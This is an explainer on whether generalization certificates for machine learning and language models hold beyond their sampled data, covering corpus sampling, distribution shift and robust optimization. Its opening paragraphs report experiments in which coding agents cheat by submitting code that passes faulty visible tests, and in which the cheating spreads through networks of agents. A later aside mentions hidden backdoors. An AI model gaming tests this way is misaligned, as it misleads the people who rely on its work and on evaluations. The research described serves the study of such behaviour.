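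Even one sentence in the input could lead lone agents to cheat, and 30 of 68 did so after reading that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly, since 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had almost always marked as rejected. Other models reacted differently, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the results do not show how often such cheating happens in ordinary use. Vaid recommends letting agents see others' graded work during evaluations, which would make the test inputs more like those that teams encounter.

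Teams also violate independence. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. (On a second problem, none of the agents cheated.)

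To certify the average share of cheaters in such networks, we would have to count each network as one example, just as the first bounds for language models counted each document as one. With 12 networks, the margin would be 35 points even if all of them had been set up alike. A margin of five points would take about 600 networks. If we wrongly counted all 3,072 agents as independent examples, we would get a margin of 2.2 points.

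## Whether a language model has a training distribution

The confidence parameter δ refers to repeated draws of the sample. Vaid could draw again by setting up another 12 networks of agents, and the pet website could collect another 10,000 photographs. It is less clear what a repeated draw would be for the text that trains a language model. Developers typically download a large part of the web, remove spam and duplicate pages, give some sources extra weight and put everything in order. This produces a single collection, and applying the bounds to language models requires treating it as the outcome of a random draw.

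Linguists faced this problem earlier. Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, argues that they should give up significance tests on text collections because nobody picked the texts at random from the language. Koplenig rejects an older objection, that people never choose their words at random, because the tests require only that the sample is selected at random. A botanist who picks flowers at random in a rainforest can estimate how many are blue without assuming anything random about their color.

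### What each bound draws

In their first bounds for language models, Lotfi and colleagues treated each document as one draw from the process that produced the corpus. The bound then limits the average loss on other documents from that process. But in a note in the same paper, they describe the documents as drawn from the dataset itself, which is a different population.

They also computed a bound for sequences. They cut OpenWebText into pieces of 1,024 tokens and drew pieces at random from this fixed set. The draws are independent by design, because independence depends on the sampling method, not on how similar the pieces are. They acknowledge that the bound therefore covers only sequences from a finite dataset. Their later token-level bound redraws single tokens.

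| What is random | What stays fixed | SubLoRA certificate, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | The assumed source | 12.12 |
| Sequences of 1,024 tokens | The finished corpus | 12.09 |
| Each next token | The text before it | 10.49 |

The first two certificates have almost the same value, although one applies to documents that nobody has collected and the other to text already on disk. A reader therefore cannot tell from the number alone which population it refers to.

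If the population is the text on disk, engineers can get a certificate much more easily by picking 10,000 sequences at random after training and measuring the loss on them. With smoothing at α = 0.1, the loss has a range of about 19 bits, so Hoeffding's margin is about 0.23 bits. The ordinarily trained network had a sequence-level certificate of 65.37 bits. If its loss on the corpus is close to the 4.35 bits it scored on validation data, the random sample would certify about 4.7 bits for the smoothed network, without any compression.

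### New tokens in old contexts

Let x₁, …, xₘ be the tokens of the corpus, and let Xᵢ be a fresh draw of the i-th token given the tokens that actually came before it. The token-level theorem limits

(1/m) × sum over i of E[ −log₂ p(Xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ],

where p is the model's probability and the expectation E is over Xᵢ alone. An ordinary risk would also average over new versions of the preceding text.

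Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "Yesterday, the weather was nice and we went out." At the word "nice", the expectation is over "nice", "bad" and everything else that might have followed. At the next word, the context is "Yesterday, the weather was nice", even if the fresh draw was "bad", so the fresh tokens never form a new document. Lotfi and colleagues write that the bound ensures generalization on the training contexts, "but not on data with contexts that are different".

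How informative the theorem is depends on how uncertain the next token is. If only one continuation is possible, the fresh token always equals the training token, so the theorem adds nothing to the training loss. Lotfi and colleagues argue that text usually leaves many continuations open. They measured the entropy (average uncertainty, in bits) of LLaMA2-7B's predictions on contexts from the Amber dataset. It was high for many tokens, especially at the start of a sentence, and on average it was as high at position 768 as at position 128. A model that had only memorized the corpus would therefore do badly on fresh tokens.

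This is a good argument against pure memorization, though the measurements probably overstate the effect, because a well-calibrated but imperfect model has higher entropy on average than the true distribution.

The paper also reports that the averaged quantity tracks performance on other tasks. It estimates the quantity for four sizes of GPT-2, using fresh tokens from LLaMA2-7B. In absolute value, the correlation was 97.9% with average accuracy on standard language tasks and 99.1% with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. But with only four models, almost anything that changes steadily with size will give a high correlation. For example, the logarithm of the number of weights, which can be computed without any text, has a correlation of 97.3% with average accuracy, calculated from the accuracies the paper lists.

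The contexts in the training data are the right ones for at least one use. Biologists often design an antibody by changing a few amino acids in a known sequence, and a language model can suggest the changes. For three models trained on antibody sequences, Lotfi and colleagues certified between 1.62 and 2.41 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for guessing. But the first change a biologist accepts may create a context that was not in the training data.

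Finzi and colleagues bound the same average, so their certificates for Pythia have this restriction too.

### The corpus as the whole population

One way to avoid assuming an imaginary source is to treat the corpus as the whole population. Koplenig points out that "there is no need for statistical inference" in that case, because researchers can count. Developers can likewise compute a model's loss directly on a corpus they own. Inference is needed only if training used part of the population and the question is about the rest.

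Höltgen and Williamson (2026), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, show that learning theory works in this setting almost unchanged. They imagine an urn with l + k labeled examples, from which someone takes l for training. For a class of VC dimension h, and for k ≥ l > 2/ε, they count the draws in which some model's error on the other k examples differs from its training error by more than ε. The share of such draws is less than

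9 × (2l)^h / h! × e^(−ε²l/4).

For lines in the plane and 10,000 training points, fewer than 5% of the draws give a gap above 11.5 percentage points. The theorem does not specify the distribution the points are drawn from.

The classical i.i.d. theorems can also be applied to a random split of a fixed population. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning by Transductive Local Complexity* (2023) uses the training part and extra random numbers to construct a sample with the same distribution as independent draws from the population.

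The urn theorem is about most draws, but people want to know about the draw that happened. If engineers chose the training examples at random, they have reason to expect that their draw was not among the bad 5%. They have no such reason if the training set is everything written before a certain date and the rest is everything written later. That split is one of an enormous number of possible draws, and knowing that 95% of them are good doesn't tell us whether this one is. So this reading supports certificates for a randomly held-out part of the corpus, but not for next year's text.

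### The corpus as a sample from something larger

Most people who quote a certificate for a language model want it to cover text outside the corpus. In *How Random is a Corpus?*, Evert (2006) uses a library metaphor to show how such coverage could make sense. The randomness comes from choosing which texts to study, however orderly the sentences in them are. Evert adds that real corpora do not fully meet the assumptions.

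Some steps in preparing a web corpus keep the documents i.i.d. If a fixed rule removes every document under 100 words from an i.i.d. sample, the remaining documents are still i.i.d., but drawn from the longer documents of the source. Deduplication can break this, because whether a document stays depends on which others are in the sample. A press release that accounts for 1% of the source would make up about 1% of an i.i.d. sample, but after deduplication it appears once. The average loss on the corpus can then differ from the average loss on the source, even with unlimited data.

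The source also has no natural boundaries. Höltgen and Williamson trained models to predict people's income from US census data, using either 2017 alone or 2014 to 2017. For their well-tuned models, about 10% of the predictions for 2018 differed by at least 10% between the two versions, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Both periods are reasonable samples of "the" distribution, and the data don't determine which is right. Their argument is about predictions about people, and they accept that a fixed distribution can be a useful idealization for stable devices such as roulette wheels, but web text seems more like the census data.

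Theorists can remove the vagueness by specifying a source. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) proposes one in which each document first receives a random hidden context, such as "friends in a bar". This context and the rules of language common to all documents then determine the probability of each next token. The documents are independent, and Kong and colleagues score only the prediction of each document's last token. They say their source is meant for studying how a network can infer a document's context from the words so far, not for generating text.

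In *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026) model each document as a long chain of tokens, each of which depends directly on only a limited number of earlier ones. They note that standard ghost-sample arguments fail here, because swapping one token for an independent one affects the text around it. In their bounds, N documents of T tokens count as only N × T/τ independent examples, where τ measures how long earlier text influences what follows.

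In one version of the bound, τ refers to the whole window of text that the model reads. Overlapping windows share tokens, so under the paper's definition τ is at least four times the window length. For a window of 1,024 tokens, OpenWebText's nine billion tokens would count as at most 2.2 million examples. A certificate that covers new contexts requires this reduction, and the token-level theorem avoids it only because it doesn't cover new contexts.

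Both theories have definite results about the sources they assume, but those results are not evidence that the web is such a source. A random held-out part of the corpus cannot provide that evidence either, because it was selected in the same way as the rest.

### Doing without a distribution

Online learning guarantees hold for any sequence of examples, even one that an opponent chooses. The learner predicts each token before seeing it, then updates. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model in the class that does best over the whole sequence.

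For the loss that language models use, a simple argument gives a strong result. Suppose the learner predicts with a mixture of all the models that a code can express, and gives a model with a C-bit file the weight 2^(−C). The mixture's probability for the whole text is then at least 2^(−C) times the probability that any one of these models gives it. Taking logarithms,

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of the model + C bits.

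For LLaMA2-7B at two bits per weight, C is about 14 billion bits, or about 0.012 bits per token over Amber's 1.2 trillion tokens. The inequality does not require independence, a distribution that generates the text, or a confidence parameter δ. Nobody could run this learner, because it would have to evaluate every model in the code. *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) analyzes regret for large language models, but calls the fully online setting somewhat atypical for them because it presumes no prior training.

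A regret bound does not limit future loss. Suppose a text repeats the word "safe" a million times and then turns into random digits. A learner can have almost no regret after the first million words and still fail on the next one. The bound is also relative, so the learner may predict a text badly if every model in the class does. And it covers a learner that updates after every token, whereas developers usually freeze a model before releasing it.

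Online-to-batch conversion, a standard method set out in *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (2026), turns a regret bound into a risk bound. Model i is the model the learner holds just before it receives example i. If the examples are i.i.d., example i is independent of model i, so the model's expected loss on it equals the model's expected risk. The expected risk of a model picked at random from the N models therefore exceeds that of the best fixed model by at most the expected regret divided by N. Regret typically grows like √N, so this bound shrinks like 1/√N.

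*Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) traces the general method to a 2004 paper by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues. The method applies to a model chosen at random from the training run, not necessarily the last one. More importantly, each new example counts as a fair test only because all examples come from the same distribution. *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024) weakens the independence requirement but still defines the risk as an average over one distribution. Making a statement about new text still requires assuming a distribution.

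### After pretraining

The question can be easier to answer for later stages of training. Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to recognize pairs of questions with the same meaning. They certified an error of at most 35.27% when starting from pretrained weights, but only a vacuous 71.72% when starting from random weights. As in Zhu and colleagues' work, the pretrained weights count as part of the decoder, so the bound needs no assumption about web text except that the question pairs played no part in pretraining.

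Synthetic data can satisfy the i.i.d. assumption literally. If engineers fix a generating model and pick prompts at random from a fixed list, they can produce a million stories and always draw more from the same distribution. A certificate computed from the first million applies to later stories from this generator, but not to stories that people write. If each newly trained model generates the data for the next one, each round has its own distribution.

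In reinforcement learning, the model answers a problem, a program or a person scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The problems can be i.i.d., but the answers come from a model that changes with every update. Zhu and colleagues' certificates count problems rather than tokens, and *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) likewise treats a whole answer as a single action.

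A low error rate per token can be misleading. Suppose a model gets one token in a thousand wrong when predicting the text of correct textbook solutions. If the errors are independent, a 1,000-token answer that the model writes itself has a 63% chance of containing at least one. After the first error, the model is continuing a text that contains a mistake, and its loss on the textbook doesn't measure how well it does that.

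Some of the theory about models trained on people's preferences between answers also relies on regret. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) considers two sequences of models that compete for approval over T rounds. If their regret is small relative to T, random mixtures of each side's models from all the rounds are close to an equilibrium, where neither side could gain much by switching to another model. This result concerns which answers are preferred under a given preference function, and a preferred answer can be incorrect.

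Once the model is in use, its inputs come from users. GPT-3 learned to predict web text, and people then used it to run a text adventure game. Lotfi and colleagues conclude from the looser bounds for LLaMA2's chat versions that tuning for dialogue hurts next-token generalization. But those bounds concern text in the Amber dataset and show little about how well a chat model answers its users, while checking a random sample of real conversations would show more.

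Agents also change their own inputs. A coding agent that deletes a file will later work in a project without that file. As with Vaid's networks, it is therefore natural to count the whole episode, from the assignment of a task to its end, as one example, however many actions it contains. Episodes recorded with one version of the agent do not transfer to a new version, even if the tasks stay the same, because they contain only the situations that the old version got into.

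*Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives conditions under which decisions based on a sample also work for a whole population that reacts to those decisions. One condition is that extreme values are rare enough. Such a theory needs a model of how the population reacts, which seems hard to get for an agent that works on the open web.

If an agent keeps notes from one task to the next, its episodes may no longer be independent. If its behavior on the 500th task depends on what it wrote during the first 499, all 500 tasks form one long episode. Azuma's inequality can still bound the agent's average failure probability over the 500 tasks it has done. To estimate how such agents behave over a long run, engineers would have to start many copies with empty notes, give each its own random series of tasks, and count each copy as one example.

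## Inputs the sampled distribution never produces

A distribution's support is the set of inputs it can produce. A test set sampled from the distribution cannot cover inputs outside the support, however many photographs it contains. If the pet website accepted only daylight photographs while the engineers collected their test set, pictures from night cameras are outside the support.

### Two networks with the same certificate

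Network A is the pet classifier. Network B is a copy of A, except that it swaps "cat" and "dog" whenever the picture comes from a night camera. The test-set certificate is the same for both.

1. Every sample from the old distribution consists of daylight photographs.
2. A and B give the same label to every daylight photograph, so they make the same mistakes on every possible sample and have the same empirical risk.
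3. They also have the same risk, because the risk averages the loss over daylight photographs only.
4. Engineers compute the certificate from the empirical risk, the number of examples and δ, so both networks get 4.2%.
5. If A mislabels 3% of the night pictures, B mislabels 97% of them.

The certificate is correct for B too, since B does well on daylight photographs. It is therefore compatible with an error rate at night of either 3% or 97%, and a different extra rule could produce any rate in between. Writers on AI risk apply this argument to safety tests, and it holds equally for a spam filter.

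A bound with a complexity penalty can give the two networks different certificates. If the extra rule took 1,000 bits to write down, the code-length bound for the 100-kilobyte ImageNet network would rise by about 0.03 percentage points. But both certificates bound the average loss over the old distribution, and A and B have the same average loss there, so the higher certificate is just a looser bound on the same quantity.

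The penalty may also favor the network that does worse at night. Suppose fur color and head shape both identify an animal by day, and a network that uses color takes fewer bits to describe than one that uses shape. The network that uses color gets the better certificate but fails on night pictures, which have no color.

Nobody would build network B on purpose for a pet website, and the argument does not make such a network likely. It establishes only that the certificate gives no reason to rule B out. (Theoretical work on planted backdoors shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can hide such behavior from every efficient test.)

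### How much error the new inputs can add

How much this matters depends on how often the new inputs fall outside the old support. If a share q of next month's uploads comes from night cameras and the rest follow the old distribution, then

new risk = (1 − q) × old risk + q × error rate at night.

With q = 1% and an old risk of at most 4.2%, the new risk is at most about 5.2%, even if the network mislabels every night picture. The total variation inequality gives nearly the same limit.

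If every upload comes from a night camera, the two supports have no input in common, so the total variation distance is 1 and the inequality permits an error rate of 100%.

Engineers usually can't measure the distance. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Two samples of photographs will almost never share an image, so comparing them directly would give a distance near 1 even if both came from the same source. The distance also counts differences that would not affect any classifier in the class.

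### A bound that uses unlabeled inputs

Ben-David and colleagues therefore measure only differences that the classifiers in a given class can detect. Their setting has two labels, labeled examples from the old distribution, and m unlabeled inputs from each of the two distributions. If the class has VC dimension d, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in it satisfies

new error ≤ old error + D/2 + 4√( (2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ) + λ.

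The old error is the classifier's risk on the old distribution, which the engineers can certify in the usual way.

D measures how much the old and new inputs differ, relative to the class of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. D is twice the largest gap between these two fractions, over all pairs of classifiers, in the unlabeled samples. Engineers can estimate D by training another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and D is small if no suitable classifier can.

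The square root accounts for the sampling error in D. It is about 32 percentage points at 95% confidence for lines in the plane and 10,000 unlabeled inputs from each distribution. The million-weight network discussed earlier can have a VC dimension so large that this term alone makes the bound vacuous.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on the old and new distributions that any single classifier in the class achieves. It appears because the proof compares the engineers' classifier with this best joint classifier. On new inputs, the engineers' classifier can be wrong only where the joint classifier is wrong or where the two disagree. Apart from sampling error, their rate of disagreement on new inputs exceeds their rate on old inputs by at most D/2. Their rate on old inputs is at most the sum of their errors there. The bound on the new error is therefore the engineers' classifier's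 old error, plus D/2, plus the joint classifier's old and new errors, whose sum is λ.

Computing λ requires knowing how often classifiers are wrong on the new distribution, which the engineers cannot measure from unlabeled inputs. If they had a random sample of correctly labeled night pictures, they could measure their network's error directly and would not need the bound. In practice they have to assume that λ is small.

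Most later bounds have the same gap. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) includes a table of learning bounds in which 16 of the 24 entries are marked as containing a term that nobody can estimate. PAC-Bayes does not avoid the problem. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) notes that it is impossible to estimate which classifier does best on the new distribution without labels from it.

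Ignoring λ can reduce accuracy on new data. Many methods for adapting a network to new data try to make old and new inputs look alike inside the network, which lowers D. Siry, Hémadou and colleagues (2021), in *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation*, tried this on handwritten digits after changing only how often each digit occurred. An ordinarily trained network classified 99% of the new digits correctly, while one trained to make the two sets look alike classified 67% correctly. When the proportions of the digits differ, the two sets can match exactly inside the network only if it confuses some digits with others.

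### When no algorithm can succeed

A better algorithm might seem able to avoid these terms. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that none can without further assumptions or labels from the new distribution. They considered three assumptions that researchers often make:

- The old and new inputs look similar to the class, so D is small.
- Some classifier in the class does well on both distributions, so λ is small.
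- Any given input has the same label probabilities under both distributions, an assumption called covariate shift.

A small D and a small λ are enough for learning to succeed. Covariate shift combined with only one of them is not.

One of their constructions places many evenly spaced points on a line. The old distribution uses every other point, all labeled 0, and the new distribution uses the points in between. The classifiers are thresholds, which give one label to the left of some point and the other label to the right. Any stretch of the line holds about equal shares of the old and new points, so D is close to zero. But the new points could all be labeled 0 or all be labeled 1. An algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so it has to return the same classifier. That classifier's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more, however many examples the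 algorithm gets.

Covariate shift holds in both cases because the two distributions share no points. Siry and colleagues note that this is common for images. No picture appears in both MNIST and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, so requiring shared pictures to have the same label has no effect.

A popular remedy is to give more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* gives one case where this helps as much as possible and another where it does as much harm as possible. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and the label 1 elsewhere, while all new inputs lie above 0.9. Each classifier answers 1 below its threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold for the old data is 0.7, and the classifier with that threshold answers 0 on every new input. Reweighting counts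 only the old examples above 0.9, which moves the threshold to 1 and changes the answer on every new input to 1.

If the new inputs have the label 1, reweighting cuts the error from 100% to zero. If they have the label 0, it raises the error from zero to 100%. The engineers see the same data either way. (The second case changes the labeling rule, but interleaving old and new points as before makes both cases consistent with covariate shift.)

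Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of those examples can be unlabeled inputs from the new distribution, which are often much cheaper to obtain than labeled ones.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems are better known and seem to support a more sweeping conclusion. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose we have tasted six kinds and want to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. Whatever an algorithm predicts, of the four possible outcomes, it gets both kinds right in one, one kind right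 in two, and neither right in one. Averaged over the four, it is right half the time, the same as random guessing.

David Wolpert, who published these theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Giving the four cases equal weight in an average amounts to assuming that the six bowls we tasted tell us nothing about the other two, and so that learning is impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject Wolpert's conclusion, arguing that he gave no good reason for this assumption.

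They defend the weaker claim that any algorithm using only data does badly in some situations where another algorithm does well. Many standard methods also take a hypothesis class that the user chooses. A theorem can then show that a method does well relative to that choice, which is how they understand the guarantees of learning theory.

This criticism does not apply to the two-networks argument, which does not average over possible worlds. The argument requires only that the network could behave like B, so it cannot show that this behavior is likely.

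Two papers give reasons to expect better results than Wolpert's average. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) observes that real datasets are highly compressible, unlike nearly all the datasets in that average, and that neural networks are also biased toward simple patterns. Even language models with random weights have this bias. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains that a learner biased toward simple rules has no advantage averaged over all possible rules, but can do much better than chance if we expect the true rule to be fairly simple.

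That expectation comes from experience with real data, not from the certificate. It also may not be enough to choose between the candidates, because a rule about fur color and a rule about head shape can both be simple.

### How well networks do on new data

Networks often work on data from new sources, which is the main objection to this pessimism, but their accuracy can drop even when the new source closely resembles the old one. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested networks on a new ImageNet test set, with pictures from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, and the same instructions for labelers. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best network went from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 new images, chance can account for only about one point of the drop.

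Recht and colleagues could almost restore the old accuracies by keeping only the easiest candidate images. Small differences in how people selected the images therefore seem to explain the drop. The old procedure could presumably have produced most of the new images too, so accuracy can fall substantially even when every input is inside the support.

Yet the ranking of the networks hardly changed. A simple formula described the new accuracies well:

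new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines in a much larger experiment with more than 3,000 trained models. They first rescaled the accuracies to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

| Old data | New data | Models | R² |
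|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Remade test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Remade test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Where such a line exists, it predicts accuracy on the new data far more precisely than the total variation inequality can. On CIFAR-10, models that differed in size, length of training or amount of training data fell on the same line.

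But they also found an exception in detecting tumors in tissue images. The new images came from a hospital that had supplied no training data and whose staining and imaging differed. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. A test set from the familiar hospitals would have given these models nearly the same certificate. The models resemble networks A and B, although nobody designed them to differ.

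Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that the correlation between models' accuracy on the old data and on the new data can even become negative. Noisy labels and irrelevant features together can be enough to cause this.

More recent evidence is also mixed. *ALSA* (2025) presents a method for estimating a network's accuracy on unlabeled new data. The method's average error stayed below 10 percentage points on every dataset tested, while each competing method exceeded that on at least one. Some estimates remained accurate even when true accuracy fell by more than 30 points. But the paper says that no method can guarantee a correct estimate under all conditions. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) assumes that language models that do better on familiar data are likely to do better on unfamiliar data too, and removes this effect before comparing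 results across several new test sets.

The regularity can depend on the loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) followed one model through training. On familiar data, lower perplexity went with better answers (correlation −0.94). On unfamiliar data, the most accurate version of the model had one of the worst perplexities, because it had become overconfident. Certificates for language models in bits per token bound the same kind of loss as perplexity, so even a good value on new text would not have identified the most accurate version.

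Deliberate changes can break the pattern entirely. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) gave AI agents tasks that required reading a chart, then replaced each chart with a misleading version. Across agents, accuracy on the normal charts had almost no correlation (−0.07) with the share of solved tasks that an agent could still solve after the swap. Even the most robust agents failed about 40% of the tasks they had solved before. Because the charts were designed to mislead, the result is weak evidence about ordinary changes in data.

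All this evidence comes from outside the theorems. Researchers found the lines by labeling new data and measuring many models on it. Using a line for the next hospital assumes that hospital resembles earlier ones in the relevant ways, and the tumor study shows how that assumption can fail. Relying on such evidence is often reasonable, but the confidence parameter δ does not cover the chance that the next change is of a different kind.

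A theorem can cover part of this evidence if engineers sample hospitals as well as images. Suppose they pick ten hospitals at random from a large national list, test the network thoroughly at each, and find that it reaches the required accuracy at all ten. Each hospital counts as one example, so the exact binomial bound gives 95% confidence that the network falls short at no more than about 26% of the hospitals on the list, a limit that even ten thousand images from a single hospital could not justify.

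### What extra information buys

Distributionally robust optimization limits how far the distribution can move. Engineers can also look at the new inputs and let the classifier decline to answer some of them. In 2020 Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai and colleagues proved that this can work even if an opponent chooses the new inputs, provided the correct rule belongs to a known class of limited VC dimension.

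The algorithm starts with a classifier that fits the labeled training data. It then searches the class for another classifier that agrees with the first on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. When the search finds no more such classifiers, the first classifier must be right on nearly all the new inputs it still answers, because otherwise the correct rule would be one of them. With enough data, the algorithm also rarely abstains on inputs from the training distribution.

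Suppose the correct label switches from 0 to 1 at an unknown threshold, and the training data place that threshold between 0.4 and 0.5. Classifiers that fit the data can disagree only between those two points. The algorithm may abstain there, but it can answer safely everywhere else, including on inputs far larger than any in the training data.

Large neural networks are a much richer class. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with random labels suggest that, for almost any new input, such a class may contain another network that fits the training data equally well but labels the input differently. The algorithm would then have to abstain on nearly every new input to keep its guarantee. It must also search the whole class, which can take far too much computation.

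Adam Klivans and colleagues later developed a related approach called testable learning with distribution shift. As *From Approximation to Emergence* describes it, the learner receives labeled old data and unlabeled new inputs, and must either output a classifier with low error on the new distribution or reject the new sample as a whole. It must accept when the new inputs follow the old distribution, so it can't reject everything.

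Another option is to restrict the class so that no two members can agree on the familiar inputs and differ elsewhere. For example, two straight lines that agree at two points agree everywhere. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) proves a similar result for a simplified form of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Two one-layer models of this form that agree to within ε on every text of up to N tokens agree to within a constant multiple of ε on texts of any length. So if the correct rule has the same form, a model that matches it on all short texts will also do well on long ones.

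The proof replaces each long text with a short one on which both models give nearly the same outputs as they do on the long one. This is possible because the output of these models on a long text depends roughly on the proportions of different tokens among those the model attends to. A text of a million tokens can therefore produce nearly the same output as a much shorter one with similar proportions.

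The theorem can require an enormous N. One part of the formula grows with the sixth power of the vocabulary size, which is about 10^28 for 50,000 tokens. This length is sufficient and may be far more than necessary, but it makes the guarantee impractical for a real language model. The theorem also requires agreement on every short text, which is a much stronger condition than low average error on a sample.

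A restriction helps only with the inputs it covers. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) trained networks to compute 1/r² for points in the plane, where r is the distance from the center. Networks with a built-in rotational symmetry had an error of 0.046 at angles absent from training, about the same as at the training angles. At distances absent from training, where the symmetry does not help, their error was 4.88, compared with 2.42 for ordinary networks.

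The ordinary networks were all wrong at those distances, but they nearly agreed with one another because each had continued the curve as a straight line in the same direction. Engineers who trained several networks and took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have had no warning of the error.

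## Distributionally robust optimization and the radius it certifies

Engineers who cannot inspect the new inputs can still assume that their distribution will stay close to the sampled one. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) turns this assumption into a guarantee. The engineers choose an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions around the sampled one, and consider the model's highest risk under any of them. They can train a model to keep this risk low, or bound it for an existing model.

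The idea comes from Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on inventory planning. Early ambiguity sets contained every distribution with roughly the right mean and variance. Blanchet, Li and colleagues point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) that such a set can include distributions very unlike the data, however large the sample. Most later work therefore uses all distributions within a chosen distance, called the radius, of the sample's distribution.

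### Making old inputs more common

A simple assumption limits how much more common any input can become. If no photograph is more than B times as probable next month as it was before, then

new risk ≤ B × old risk.

The risk is a sum of losses weighted by probability, and no weight grows by more than a factor of B. With B = 2, the pet classifier's certified error rises from 4.2% to 8.4%. With B = 10, the limit is 42%, which also holds for any group of photographs that made up at least a tenth of the old uploads. (Averaging the loss over the worst such group gives one of the tail-focused losses that engineers use for disasters.)

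A fixed limit on the ratio fails if even one rare kind of photograph becomes much more common. A bound on the KL divergence instead limits the average log ratio under the new distribution Q. For a radius of ρ nats, the ambiguity set contains every Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, where P is the sampled distribution. We can imagine an opponent who reweights the inputs to produce any Q in this set.

If every mistake counts as 1, the opponent does best by making all mistakes more common by the same factor. For an old error rate e, the highest new error rate is then the largest q that satisfies

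q ln(q/e) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − e)) ≤ ρ.

For a model with an error rate of 1%, this gives the following limits.

| KL radius | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 1 | 36% |
| ln 100, about 4.6 | 100% |

For a model that errs on one input in 100, the set at a radius of ln 100, or about 4.6, includes the distribution that consists only of inputs the model gets wrong, each 100 times as common as before. For a model that errs on one input in a million, the limit on the error rate reaches 100% at ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 10,000 therefore only triples the radius at which the guarantee becomes useless.

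If the engineers have only a certified upper bound on the old error rate, they can put that bound into the formula. With a bound of 4.2% and a radius of 0.1, the new upper bound is about 16%.

If a kind of input has probability zero under P, it also has probability zero under every distribution in a KL ball around P, however large the ball's finite radius. KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(q/p) under Q. Suppose night pictures have probability zero under P, and Q gives them even one chance in a million. Then ln(q/p) is infinite for those pictures, and so is the average.

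The same problem arises if the ball is centered on the finite sample instead of the distribution it was drawn from. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that such a ball cannot contain any continuous distribution, so it usually excludes the true distribution.

KL is an f-divergence, which averages some function f of the ratio q/p under P. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) shows that f-divergence balls exclude every distribution that puts probability on inputs outside the support of P whenever f(t)/t grows without limit, as it does for KL, where f(t)/t is ln t. If f grows only in proportion to t, probability outside the support adds a finite amount to the divergence, so the ball can include distributions that put some probability there.

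### A certificate for any classifier

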